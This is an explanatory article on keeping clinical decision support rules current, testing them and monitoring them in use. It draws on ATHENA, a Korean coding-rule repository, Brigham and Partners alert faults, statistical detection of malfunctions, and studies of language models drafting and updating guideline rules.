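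An outdated rule gives the same wrong answer for every patient in the same situation until somebody edits it, whereas stale data usually affect only some patients until the next load. Outdated rules are also hard to notice, because clinicians who trained under the old guideline may find the advice familiar. The advice should show the name and year of the guideline behind it, because the "data as of" time describes only the patient's data.

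### What changes, and how the team finds out

Some changes appear in published documents and others as new rows in a pharmacy database, so the team needs to monitor several sources.

| What changes | Example | How the team finds out | What the team edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A new edition prefers a different first drug | A clinician follows the body that issues it | Conditions, drug classes, messages |
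| Threshold | The blood pressure target falls | Usually a new guideline | The number, in every rule that uses it |
| Drug availability | The hospital starts to supply a new drug | Automatic notice from the pharmacy system | Drug class lists, preferred drugs |
| Safety advice | A regulator adds a contraindication | The regulator's alerts | Conditions that block the advice |
| Local policy | The hospital chooses one thiazide as its standard | Notice from the drug committee | Preferred drug, message |

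When a guideline is revised, someone has to read the new edition from beginning to end as well as check each existing rule against it, because the knowledge base may have no rule for a newly added recommendation. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,709 guideline revisions into 12 kinds. The most common, with 541 cases, was a recommendation that the earlier edition did not contain.

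A hospital's rule may differ from the latest guideline because the hospital chose a different threshold or because it forgot to update the rule. VA's blood pressure reminder, for example, uses 140/90, while the thiazide illustration uses 130/80. A reviewer cannot tell from the number alone whether the threshold was deliberate, so the knowledge base should record the reason for it.

### Why the rules are separate from the program

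Storing rules separately from the program code lets a hospital change a threshold without rewriting the software, and lets clinicians check the rules themselves. It also reduces edits to shared code, where a mistake can disrupt unrelated rules, as happened in the Brigham upgrade.

Rules can also be hard to maintain when each one is tied to a particular piece of software. Vanderbilt University's medical centre found this when it moved its older rules to a commercial electronic health record. The university's *Legacy CDS Asset Catalog* (2018) describes rule owners and review dates that were hard to find, duplicated logic that staff had to keep synchronised, and hidden dependencies between rules.

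Keeping the medical rules in a knowledge base separate from the program lets an analyst change a drug dose in two minutes. The analyst can mistype the dose just as easily, so changes to the knowledge base need the same controls as changes to the program.

### ATHENA's knowledge base

ATHENA's designers built its hypertension knowledge base in Protégé, Stanford's software for structuring expert knowledge. According to *Implementing clinical practice guidelines while taking account of changing evidence*, the knowledge base specifies which patients are eligible, how to classify their risk, their blood pressure targets, and which other diseases affect the choice of drug. It also holds the recommended drug classes for patients with those diseases, the preferred drugs within each class, and the messages clinicians see. Clinical experts can edit these entries to add new evidence or settle points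 the guideline leaves unclear.

The first version of ATHENA followed JNC 6, the 1997 edition of the main US hypertension guideline, and VA's own guideline. The team later upgraded it to JNC 7, which appeared in 2003. JNC 6 recommended starting most patients with uncomplicated hypertension on a diuretic or a beta blocker, whereas JNC 7 preferred a thiazide for most patients. ATHENA is designed so that developers can make a change like this in the entries for drug classes without changing the program that interprets them. Chan and colleagues still warn that any change after release can introduce new errors, and they cite the JNC 7 upgrade as an example of the changes to expect.

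The rules had to keep up with changes in drugs as well as guidelines. The team expected VA to alter its formulary, the list of drugs it supplies, during the ATHENA trial, so they set up a system to alert them to new blood pressure drugs. VA did add one during the trial, an angiotensin receptor blocker called irbesartan. An engine that did not recognise irbesartan could have suggested a second drug of the same class.

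According to Stanford University's *Mary Goldstein's CDS System at VA Palo Alto Health Care System*, a descendant of ATHENA called Med Safe CDS was in use there nearly 25 years after the original work. It covers diabetes and other diseases as well as hypertension, and still uses Protégé and some of the early program code. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* describes a project that applied the same design to opioid treatment for chronic pain. The system has probably lasted as much because its experts stayed with it as because of its software, since even an easily edited knowledge base becomes outdated if nobody edits it.

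### A Korean hospital's versioned rules

*Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) shows in more detail how to store rules as data. It describes the first year of a system at the 820-bed NHIS Ilsan Hospital in Korea. The system checks diagnosis coding, not treatment, so its results don't show whether an engine gives good medical advice.

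The hospital's payments depend partly on the diagnoses its staff code. A national review agency can reject a diagnosis if the record lacks the evidence the agency requires, but the hospital learns of the rejection only 9 to 18 months after the patient goes home. The agency may require proof of drainage or another qualifying treatment for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), even when the diagnosis is medically sound. The hospital built the system to find doubtful codes before submitting claims.

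The rules have four layers:

| Layer | What it holds | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The agency's original text, its status and the reason for each revision | 11 | Requirements for pleural effusion |
| Clinical concepts | The codes and search conditions for one idea | 271 | Drainage through the skin |
| Attributes | The facts needed to judge each diagnosis | 77 | Whether this patient had drainage |
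| Decision rules | Combinations of facts joined by "and" or "or" | 96 | Whether the record meets the requirements |

Staff define a concept such as drainage once and use it in the rules for several diseases. If a new procedure code for drainage appears, they add it only to that definition. A mistake in the definition affects every rule that uses the concept.

Each night a program collects data from 14 sources and fully reloads every hospital stay with an admission or discharge in the past 14 days. The system then applies the rules, and on weekday mornings it emails the coders a list of doubtful cases with the facts behind each one.

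From July 2025 to June 2026, the system checked 17,138 diagnoses or hospital stays and flagged 576. Coders confirmed 50 of these (8.7%) as errors.

| Type of check | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the agency often rejects | 360 | 13 | 3.6% |
| Unusually costly stays that may lack a diagnosis | 134 | 17 | 12.7% |
| Whether a condition was present on admission | 82 | 20 | 24.4% |

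That share would be too low for pop-ups, but the coders had only about two cases to check per working day. The figures don't show how many errors the system missed, because the agency had not finished its own review. The department that ran the system also judged the flagged cases, so nobody independent has confirmed the 50 errors.

The rules also proved outdated in two cases that year, one of low blood sodium and one of pleural effusion, which the agency rejected under stricter standards. Staff could add the new criteria as new versions without changing the program, and they kept the old versions, so an investigator can still see which criteria applied to an earlier case. But staff learned that the rules were out of date from the rejections, not from the versioning system. With an engine that recommends treatment, they might not find out until a patient is injured.

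One staff member led the system's development over about six months alongside other duties, and the hospital spent no extra money. Shin and Hwang estimate that coders spent a total of 1 to 1.5 hours a week checking the flagged cases. This excludes time spent updating the rules, which a hospital planning a similar system would need to estimate separately.

### A maintenance procedure

*Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management* advises organisations to plan maintenance early and set aside resources for it. The plan can start with a record for every rule. The example below is for the thiazide rule.

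| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clinical owner | A named primary care doctor and a named deputy |
| Source | Guideline, edition and exact recommendation |
| Local differences | Any departure from the source, the reason and who approved it |
| In force | Start date and, after retirement, end date |
| Next review | In 12 months, or when a new guideline, thiazide or safety warning appears |
| Dependencies | Value sets for hypertension, thiazides and potassium |
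| Change history | Old and new wording, editor, approver, date and reason |

The clinical owner should be one person, because members of a committee may each leave a new guideline for someone else to read. When the owner is due to leave the hospital, their manager needs to name a successor before the handover.

The review date is there to catch changes that nobody noticed when they happened. *Multidisciplinary Development and Initial Validation of a Clinical Knowledge Base*, which concerns chronic lung disease, proposes an update every one or two years. Guideline bodies commonly aim to revise their recommendations every two to three years, but the main asthma and chronic obstructive lung disease guidelines change annually. The paper's plan also allows small corrections at any time, limits the number of people who can edit, and repeats the internal validation after each major update. A safety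 warning can't wait for the next scheduled review, so the owner also needs the power to suspend a rule the same day.

Updating a rule involves clinicians, who understand the guideline but often not the computer logic, and programmers, who have the opposite problem. *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) describes a process in which the team first breaks the medical text into simple sentences that contain only medical concepts, numbers and words such as "and", "or" and "not". After the programmer encodes them, the team translates the code back into similar sentences for the clinicians to check. The first attempt contained many errors in both logic and medical concepts. For the thiazide rule, a clinician could spot "potassium below 3.4 or not recorded" more easily in such a sentence than in program code. After this check, the team runs regression tests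 to confirm that the rest of the engine still behaves as before.

The software should write the change log itself and block any edit it can't log. Staff should not be able to change the rules any other way, such as by editing the database directly. Brigham's manual log did not include the accidental edit to the lead-screening rule. The log also needs to cover shared drug lists and value sets, because changing one can alter a rule's behaviour without changing its wording.

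Retiring unused rules reduces maintenance work and removes pointless alerts, but a rule that never fires may be broken. Before retiring it, someone should test it on a patient record that should trigger it. If the rule fires, its owner can decide whether it is still useful. Whoever retires a rule should give it an end date and keep its text, so that an investigator can later reconstruct what a doctor saw.

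A rough estimate of the yearly staff time is

hours = (R × r) + (C × c)

where R is the number of scheduled reviews, r the hours for each, C the number of changes and c the hours for each. Suppose an engine has 100 rules and the team reviews each one yearly, with two hours of a clinician's time and one of an analyst's. If 20 rules also need a change that takes 12 hours to write, check and test, the total is 300 + 240 = 540 hours, or roughly a third of a full-time post. These numbers are assumptions, and a hospital could replace them after timing its first ten reviews. The clinician's share is probably the hardest to secure, because it competes with seeing patients.

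### Language models that write rules

Language models could reduce this work by drafting rules from a guideline. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on UK guidelines for diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer. The model listed the medical terms, then listed the relationships between them, and finally wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the guideline text.

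Gupta and colleagues report that 54.8% of the lung cancer translations were judged completely correct. A simpler method that wrote the rules in one step scored 58.2%, but the difference was not significant. The pancreatic rules scored higher, perhaps partly because all the worked examples in the instructions came from the pancreatic guideline. Most errors were omissions, such as leaving out the word "urgent", and the model rarely invented content. It also failed to handle the order of events in a recommendation to scan a patient before draining the bile duct.

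The team then tested the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient cases. On average, 89% of the system's recommendations were correct, but it made only 77% of the recommendations it should have. Most of these errors occurred because the model misread the case descriptions. The cases used only about 64% of the rules, so the test provides little evidence about the rest. The researchers consider the system unready for clinical use and expect expert review to remain necessary.

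Asking a model to write rules from its general knowledge is less reliable. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, asked eight models, now mostly superseded, for rules to sort Covid-19 patients by risk. They compared these with rules written by senior clinicians, using 3,277 assessments of 109 patients. The best combination of model and instructions agreed with the clinicians' rules 81.7% of the time on average. But results varied greatly when the same request was repeated ten times. For Claude 4 Sonnet with one style of instruction, agreement ranged from 2.3% to 85.3%.

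Some of the generated rules also failed to label patients with missing data as "uncertain". This is the closed-world problem again, and a reviewer who tests only complete records would miss the error.

These results don't mean that a model should read the guideline afresh for every patient. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), Lu, Guo and colleagues used GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to draft rule code, then audited, tested and corrected it before freezing it. Given the same facts about lung cancer patients, the frozen rules chose the reference treatment category 79.9% of the time, compared with at most 59.5% for a small language model that applied the guideline itself. A stronger model might narrow the gap, but the frozen rules also give the same answer every time for the same facts. The researchers note that their checks were not independent clinical validation.

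### Language models that update rules or find outdated ones

Updating an existing rule is a different task because the model must drop the old advice as well as add the new. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models an old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline, and used another language model to score the results. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%.

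A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, made errors by leaving out important qualifications, applying advice to the wrong group of patients, or changing the strength of a recommendation. When one recommendation replaced another, it identified 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated 41.1%. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of its answers and found 144 incomplete updates, of which 61 were clinically wrong. Instructing it to prioritise the revised evidence reduced outdated content but did not significantly increase the share of complete updates.

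Large language models have had mixed success in finding outdated guidance. For *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), Knauer, Greß and colleagues gave two models a 2021 German lymphoma guideline in August 2025 and asked them to search the web for evidence that should change it. Experts had already drafted a revision, but it was confidential until October. It contained 30 substantive changes. OpenAI's o4-mini-high predicted 40% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.7%, counting partial matches as half. Both missed all four changes to radiotherapy.

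The models often overstated the evidence, and they presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard treatment in Germany. The OpenAI model also invented 12 studies. A hospital that relied on either model to watch for new evidence would have missed more than half of the changes, though newer models may do better.

The same models were more useful for checking existing text. In 28 recently updated guidelines, they found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document and several clinically relevant ones, including invalid scoring formulas and incorrect definitions of cancer stages. The researchers checked every flag by hand, but that check doesn't show how many errors the models missed.

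Language models can also introduce outdated knowledge. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may support outdated advice with evidence that was valid under an earlier guideline, which makes the error harder to detect. Reviewers therefore have to check the edition of the cited guideline as well as the argument.

A clinician who checks a model's draft by looking for each part of the rule in the guideline will catch invented content but may miss a dropped condition. Looking for each of the guideline's qualifications in the rule is slower, but it catches omissions, which are the more common error. For now, it makes sense to let a model draft rules or list possible problems, but to put a rule into use only after a clinician has approved its exact wording.

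### Local editing or central supply

Every hospital that writes its own rules repeats work others have done. *PathWISE* (2026) cites one project in which experts had to help write 296 rules. Yet *Ontologies Applied in Clinical Decision Support System Rules* notes that organisations do not routinely share or reuse such rules.

Hospitals can instead get rules from a central supplier, such as a record vendor, a company that sells medical content or a national body. One expert team can then read each new guideline for many hospitals, which especially helps small clinics that have nobody to do it.

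Supplying rules from a central source doesn't guarantee prompt or thorough review. *Checklist for Early Recognition and Treatment of Acute Illness (CERTAIN)* describes an international project that produced 214 advice cards on acute illness over three years. Peer reviewers had checked 59% of the cards, and the project's ordinary document tools could not update its software, phone apps and booklets at the same time. An error at the central source also spreads widely, as the QRISK2 mapping fault did.

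Local editors know which drugs the pharmacy supplies, what the hospital has decided and how their clinics use codes. The outside rules in the Indianapolis comparison did not always fit these local conditions. Local staff can also correct an error the same day instead of waiting for a supplier.

Finding clinicians with time to maintain the rules is probably harder than getting tools to edit them locally. *Comparison of clinical knowledge management capabilities* found little difference between the editing tools in commercial record systems and those in four leading hospital-built systems, although it relied on what vendors reported about their own products.

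Most hospitals would do best with a mixture of central and local maintenance. A central team can maintain drug classes, contraindications and national recommendations, because these are largely the same everywhere. Each hospital needs its own staff to maintain code mappings, preferred drugs and local policies. *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025) describes an arrangement for cancer care that starts with national guidelines and adds the hospital's own rules, which take priority.

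Layering local rules over central ones is risky because a local rule can block a later central update. If a hospital sets its blood pressure target at 140/90 and the central target later falls to 130/80, the hospital's target stays at 140/90. Each local exception should record the version of the central rule it replaced. When the supplier changes the central rule, the software can alert the exception's local owner, who must either renew the exception with a reason or remove it.

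## Testing the engine and monitoring it in use

Testing before release mostly finds faults that affect many patients or that testers thought to look for. Rare faults appear only after the engine has processed thousands of patients' records, and others begin years later when a connected system changes. A hospital therefore has to keep checking the engine after clinicians start to use it.

### Listing hazards in advance

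The developers of ATHENA tried to anticipate how advice about drugs could cause errors. *Patient Safety in Guideline-Based Decision Support for Hypertension Management* (2001) sorts the possible errors into categories and describes design features to reduce them. Chan and colleagues list eight hazards from that work. The table applies them to the thiazide rule, with illustrative examples and checks.

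| Hazard | Example | Check or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data lead to a contraindicated drug | No potassium result reaches the engine | Remove each fact from a test patient in turn |
| The recommended drug interacts with another | The patient takes digoxin | Test patients on each interacting drug |
| The program logic is wrong | "Below 3.4" entered as "above 3.4" | Test values on both sides of each threshold |
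| The engine disrupts the clinician's priorities | A blood pressure pop-up during a visit for chest pain | Watch clinicians use it |
| The clinician lacks knowledge the advice assumes | The doctor does not know the dose limit | Show the limit beside the suggestion |
| The clinician expects the engine to catch every problem | The doctor stops checking for interactions | State what the engine did not check |
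| The engine shows too much information | The potassium warning is the ninth line | Time clinicians as they find the key fact |
| The engine advises on a case it was not designed for | The patient is pregnant | Confirm that no advice appears |

Test patients can expose hazards that come from data, logic or unsuitable cases. To find hazards that depend on how people use the advice, someone has to observe clinicians as they work. The eight hazards do not include stale data or advice that fails to appear, so a hospital should add both to its own list.

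### Test patients for the thiazide rule

A test patient is a fictional record for which the team has decided the correct output in advance. The thiazide rule has four true-or-false conditions, which makes 16 combinations, but five test patients are enough to show that every condition has an effect. One meets all four conditions, and each of the others fails a different one. If the programmer left out a condition, the patient who fails only that condition will wrongly get the advice.

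Testing requires more test patients because "no contraindication" covers several diseases, and the rule could be missing any of them. Each threshold also requires a test patient whose result is exactly on the boundary. The rule treats potassium below 3.4 as low, so a test patient with a result of 3.4 shows whether the programmer wrote "below" or "at or below".

The team also has to test records with missing or outdated facts, since a rule that handles every complete record correctly can still fail on these. The three patients below are illustrations, with the safeguards described earlier in place, including a live re-check of potassium.

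| | Complete record | Missing fact | Outdated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Hypertension, ICD-10 code I10 | Same | Same |
| Blood pressure | 152/94 today | Same | Same |
| Medicines | No thiazide, list reviewed today | Same | Same |
| Potassium | 4.1 today | No result | 4.1 three weeks ago in the engine's copy, 2.9 today in the live record |
| Other contraindications | None | None | None |
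| Correct output | Suggests a thiazide | Suggests checking potassium first | No thiazide suggestion |
| Fault the test can expose | A broken mapping, or a rule that cannot fire | A missing result treated as normal | No live re-check |

An engine that had stopped running would pass the test with the outdated potassium result, because the correct output is no advice. The team should always run such a test together with one where the correct output is advice.

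Test patients' records also go out of date. A program has to refresh the dates before each run, or a blood pressure reading meant to be current will soon be a month old. Outdated codes are easier to overlook. In the Brigham amiodarone fault, the alert kept working for patients with the old drug code, so a daily test using a permanent test patient created before the change would have kept passing. Somebody needs to re-enter the test patients' drugs and results regularly, through the screens that clinicians use, so that the records pick up current codes.

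When an engine chooses among many drugs, the correct output may not be obvious. In *Offline testing of the ATHENA Hypertension decision support system knowledge base*, a physician recommended drugs for 100 test cases, using the guidelines and a written description of the engine's rules. Comparing these recommendations with ATHENA's revealed 19 discrepancies. The error could be the physician's or the engine's, so someone has to trace each discrepancy. The physician should decide before seeing the engine's answer, because automation bias can affect testers as well as prescribers.

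There is no agreed number of test cases that makes an engine safe to release. *Test Case Selection in Pre-Deployment Testing of Complex Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Tso, Yuen and colleagues, 2016) describes testing ATHENA after the team had encoded newer hypertension guidelines, and notes that the field has no consensus on testing standards. A hospital can at least record which conditions, thresholds and missing facts its tests cover, so that a reviewer can look for gaps.

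### Comparing extracted data with charts

Test patients include only what their authors thought of, so they may lack the half tablets, cancelled results and restarted prescriptions found in real charts. The team therefore needs to repeat the chart comparison it used to check its mapping, this time on the finished engine, using each chart as it stood when the engine's data were copied. The sample should again include patients for whom the engine gave no advice.

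The number of charts determines what the team can conclude. If the engine has a wrong fact for a share p of patients, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen charts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects 5% of patients, the chance of finding no errors in 60 charts is about 4.6%. Sixty charts without an error are therefore reasonable evidence that fewer than one patient in 20 is affected. To reach a similar conclusion about one patient in 100, the team needs about 300 charts.

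Random samples often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 60 charts has about a 6% chance of including an affected patient. The team can improve its chances by adding unusual records, such as those of patients with very long diagnosis lists, drugs from outside prescribers or recent prescription changes.

### Rerunning every rule after a change

Regression testing means rerunning the tests for all rules after any change, even the tests for rules that nobody intended to alter. Wright and colleagues recommend it after every change to decision support and every major upgrade of the record software. They also advise that someone other than the analyst who built a rule should test it.

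Testing hundreds of rules by hand would take too long, but software can do much of it. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes automatic tests for the Epic record at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, using free software called FitNesse. The paper's example is an alert that appears if an emergency nurse scans the barcode of an oral drug for a patient with a suspected stroke who has not had a swallowing test. A stroke can impair swallowing, so the patient may inhale a tablet.

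The method works as follows:

1. Before building the alert, analysts and nurses agree on its behaviour and write it in spreadsheet tables. The tables cover where the alert applies, what triggers it, its medical logic, the choices on the screen and what happens after each choice.
2. FitNesse reads the alert's settings from the record's database and compares them with the tables. At first every test fails, because the alert does not exist yet.
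3. The analyst builds the alert until all the tests pass.
4. The tests move into the live system with the alert and join a permanent collection that the software can rerun at any time.

One test showed that an analyst had set a lockout to two hours instead of 24, so the alert would have interrupted nurses far too often. At the time of the report, the permanent test collection contained 6,126 checks and took 165 seconds to run. Once a template exists, an analyst needs 25 to 75 minutes to prepare a test.

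These tests read settings but do not confirm that advice appears on a clinician's screen, so the team checks that with a separate tool that imitates a user. A nightly run would probably have exposed the accidental edit to Brigham's lead-screening rule the next day, because the edit changed the rule's settings. It would have missed the amiodarone fault unless another test compared the pharmacy's codes with those in the rule. Basit and colleagues test some shared lists this way.

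### Testing in the live system

A rule that works in the test copy can fail in the live system, where the codes, users and connections may differ. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend testing rules in the live system too. The safest way to start is in silent mode, in which the rule runs on real patients' data and records each time it fires but shows nothing to clinicians.

Basit and colleagues ran the swallowing alert silently during a two-week stage of development and found that it fired too rarely. The rule checked only for oral drugs scheduled at set times, but emergency doctors often order drugs "as needed". All the automatic tests had passed because the written specification also omitted as-needed orders. After correcting the rule, the team ran it silently for about another 24 hours before making it visible to nurses.

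Test patients in the live system need a clear label so that nobody treats or bills them, and the hospital has to exclude them from its alert counts.

An engine needs the closest monitoring in the first months after release. *Feasibility study of a novel mHealth clinical decision support application* reports on an app that helped community health workers in rural Guatemala manage hypertension. Eleven errors in 217 visits (about 5%) led to wrong drug recommendations, all in the first three months. Eight came from a single fault, in which the app failed to recommend a statin at the first monthly follow-up. The study team found the fault during routine testing before visits and corrected the advice by hand.

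In two other errors, the app wrongly reduced or replaced a drug because it had carried side effects forward from the previous month. A supervising physician found both errors by reviewing the visits. A large hospital cannot have a physician review every recommendation, but it could have one review a new rule's recommendations for the first few weeks, or it could release the rule in one clinic first.

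### Clinicians' comments on ATHENA

Chan and colleagues monitored ATHENA throughout its 15-month trial at nine sites, where the engine displayed advice to 91 clinicians at 19,859 visits. Each pop-up had a comment box, and the system linked every comment to the patient on the screen. A program also searched the engine's log files for exceptions, which are unexpected errors that occur while software is running, and emailed them to the programmers for daily analysis.

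Forty-four of the 91 clinicians wrote 835 comments. The median was 8.5 per person, and one clinician wrote 140. A researcher usually read each comment within a week and looked for signs of a fault. Most reports of errors were mistaken. For example, a clinician might dispute a diagnosis that was in the record, or mention a drug reaction that nobody had entered.

Twenty-three comments (2.8%) led the team to four faults in the data. The last column applies each fault to the thiazide rule.

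| Fault | Comments | Cause | Possible effect on the thiazide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active prescriptions missing | 19 | The way VistA updated a prescription's status led to active drugs being labelled inactive | Suggests a second thiazide |
| Diagnoses missing | 2 | A stop command, introduced while testing an update to the extraction program, limited the number of diagnosis codes | Gives no advice, or misses a contraindication |
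| Wrong drug reaction | 1 | The data conversion attached a reaction to another substance to a drug | Wrongly rules out a thiazide |
| Expired prescription listed as active | 1 | VistA's status flag led to the wrong label | Gives no advice |

All four faults lay between VistA and the engine, and the clinicians' comments revealed no errors in the medical rules. The exception log contained little of use, and almost all its entries concerned technical problems outside ATHENA. A wrong prescription status is still a valid entry, which probably explains why the software ran normally.

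The method took little effort. The team received about 13 comments a week, and one in every 36 was useful. It also caught faults that testing would probably have missed, since the 23 useful comments came from nearly 20,000 visits. Free text was important because a clinician could name the missing drug, which gave the programmers a patient and a fact to trace.

But two of the four faults were each found through a single comment, so others may have gone unreported. More than half of the clinicians never used the box. Participation could be much lower elsewhere. Chan and colleagues cite a medical centre where clinicians interacted with a cholesterol advice system at only 20 of 2,610 visits.

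### Why comments miss silent failures

A comment box appears only when the engine displays something. ATHENA's pop-up appeared for every eligible patient at a scheduled visit, so a clinician could notice a wrong fact even when the engine had omitted a suggestion. Clinicians don't have this opportunity when an engine displays something only if a rule fires.

Clinicians notice when a familiar pop-up disappears completely, but they are much less likely to notice that one rule has stopped working for one group of patients. The few clinicians who phoned or emailed the ATHENA team were reporting technical failures, such as all advice being missing.

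Even complaints about visible errors may not reach anyone who can act on them. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that Brigham's users often knew about malfunctions while its software developers and safety leaders mostly did not.

*Cranky comments*, by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, shows how much information such complaints can contain. Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group that includes Brigham, let users type a reason when they overrode an alert in its newer Epic record. It kept the comments for audit, and their value for finding faults became clear only when a student noticed how frustrated many of them sounded.

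For each of the 120 rules with at least ten comments, the researchers read up to 50 comments and checked the complaints against patients' records. They classified 62 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement, together 27% of all the rules that had fired during the study. A single firing that contradicted a rule's stated logic was enough to classify it as broken, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the alerts were wrong.

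One rule that warned about low potassium in patients on digoxin also mistakenly fired when the potassium result was text, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After analysts restricted the rule to numerical results, it went from firing 977 times a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database put it in a separate class.

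Searching comments on alerts for angry words and punctuation was a good way to decide which rules to investigate first. Of the 20 rules with the highest share of such "cranky" comments, 16 had a malfunction, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Ranking the rules with a trained text classifier put 17 malfunctioning rules in the top 20 but required much more preparation. Ranking them by how often their alerts received a comment put only eight there, which was worse than chance.

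The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the hospital group decided to read them all. Its analysts now get a daily email of the previous day's comments, with the cranky ones highlighted. Reading the comments can reveal a rule that has been wrong since its first day, which a method that looks for changes in the number of alerts will miss.

### Comparing firings with an expected number

To detect missing advice, a hospital can predict how often each rule should fire and compare the prediction with the actual count. Wright and colleagues used a simple model for the Brigham faults:

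E = a + bt + cw

E is the expected number of firings on a given day, t is the number of days since the start of the data, and w is 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays. The term bt allows for gradual growth in the number of patients, and c is usually negative because fewer alerts fire at weekends. A statistics program estimates a, b and c using data from a period when the rule worked properly. The difference between E and the actual count is the estimated number of missing or extra alerts.

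Wright and colleagues used the model to measure faults they had already found. A hospital can detect new ones by calculating E each morning for the previous day and raising an alarm if the actual count is too far from E.

Suppose a rule fires an average of 40 times a day, ignoring weekends, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily count normally varies) of 6. If the rule stops firing, the next day's count is 0, which is 40 / 6 = 6.7 standard deviations below average. A drop this large almost never happens by chance, so the alarm goes off that day.

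A slow decline is much harder to detect. Suppose staff gradually adopt a new drug code that the rule does not recognise, and firings fall by 1% a month. Weekly means vary less than daily counts, so the hospital uses them. The standard error of a seven-day mean is

6 / √7 = 2.27

With an alarm limit of three standard errors, the weekly mean can fall to 40 − 6.8 = 33.2 before it leaves the normal range. The average after m months is 40 × 0.99ᵐ, which reaches 33.2 when m is about 18.5. The alarm would therefore go off after about 18 months, by which time roughly 2,000 alerts would be missing. A random low week could trigger it somewhat earlier.

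A narrower limit would detect the decline sooner but produce more false alarms. If a hospital checks the daily counts of 200 rules against limits of three standard deviations, chance alone produces about four false alarms a week.

Adding up small shortfalls is more effective. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum. Each week the program calculates

new total = old total + (40 − weekly mean) − 1.1

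and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Subtracting 1.1 stops ordinary variation from accumulating. With an alarm limit of 11.3, the same 1% decline would trigger the alarm after about six and a half months. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* applies this type of method to English prescribing and shows examples in which it flagged changes that built up over a year or more. It compares each practice or region with its peers, which largely cancels seasonal effects. A hospital could compare its clinics in the same way, but that would not reveal a fault that affected them all equally.

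Any of these methods can miss a slow decline if the program keeps recalculating the normal level from recent weeks, because the normal level then falls along with the count. The hospital should keep a fixed reference period and change it only when someone can explain why the count has moved.

The other risk comes from dividing the count by the number of eligible patients. This adjusts for busy and quiet weeks, but it can hide a fault if both numbers depend on the same mapping. For example, if clinics adopt a hypertension code that the engine does not recognise, the thiazide suggestions and the engine's count of patients with hypertension will both fall, and the ratio may look normal. Total clinic visits are a safer denominator because they don't depend on diagnosis codes.

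Counts are also of little use for rules that rarely fire. If firings are random, only 1% of gaps last longer than about 4.6 times the average interval. For a rule that fires once a month on average, a gap would have to last more than four months to be that unusual. A test patient in the live system can show in a day that the rule has stopped firing.

### How well automatic detection works

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) examined five years of firings from 226 rules at Oregon Health and Science University. One expert looked at a graph of each rule's firings and found 21 suspicious patterns. The researchers confirmed four as malfunctions, attributed eight to harmless changes, and could not determine the cause of the other nine.

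Neither users nor analysts had previously identified any of the four malfunctions:

- An alert about ordering the blood thinner enoxaparin relied on a dummy drug entry. Routine maintenance of the pharmacy list replaced it with the real one, and firings fell from 60 or more a month to fewer than ten.
- Staff switched off a flu vaccination alert after each season and forgot to switch it on again for two winters.
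- An alert about missing height measurements, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses, stopped when the clinic it was tied to became inactive in the record software.
- An alert about antiplatelet drugs at least doubled its firings after an edit that should have reduced them. Nobody could explain why.

Three of the four were silent failures. The researchers estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will probably find one or two malfunctions a year.

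Kassakian and colleagues also tested control charts, which flag a count that leaves its usual range or follows an unlikely pattern, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average. Only 154 of the rules had a history stable enough for the charts. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns they could be used on, a reported sensitivity of 95%. The expert had found only 29% of the flagged rules suspicious. Both figures measure agreement with an expert looking at graphs, so they don't show what share of real malfunctions the charts would catch. For example, only the visual review revealed the problem with the flu alert.

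Later methods aim to detect a change within days. *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring* (Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht) first removes the weekly pattern so that the normal Saturday drop does not look like a fault. *Change-Point Detection for Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Liu, Wright and colleagues) describes a second method, which compares three explanations for an unusual count: normal variation, a one-day spike or a lasting shift. The method waits one more day to distinguish a spike from a shift.

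On 14 rules with 22 known changes, the second method took an average of 3.32 days to detect a change when it wrongly flagged 1% of normal days. Allowing false alarms on 5% of normal days cut the delay to 1.18 days. A hospital with 200 rules would get about two false alarms a day at the lower rate and ten at the higher. The researchers also simulated changes of different sizes, and all the methods they tested performed close to random guessing when firings rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth. The slow decline in the illustration takes about 18 months to amount to a fall of a sixth.

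No single method has caught every kind of fault. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested six statistical models on four alerts with known malfunctions. Five models detected the faults in the lead-screening and pneumococcal vaccination alerts, while the sixth detected the gradual amiodarone fault. A test on four known cases can't establish how often the models would raise false alarms across a whole hospital.

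### A spike without a software fault

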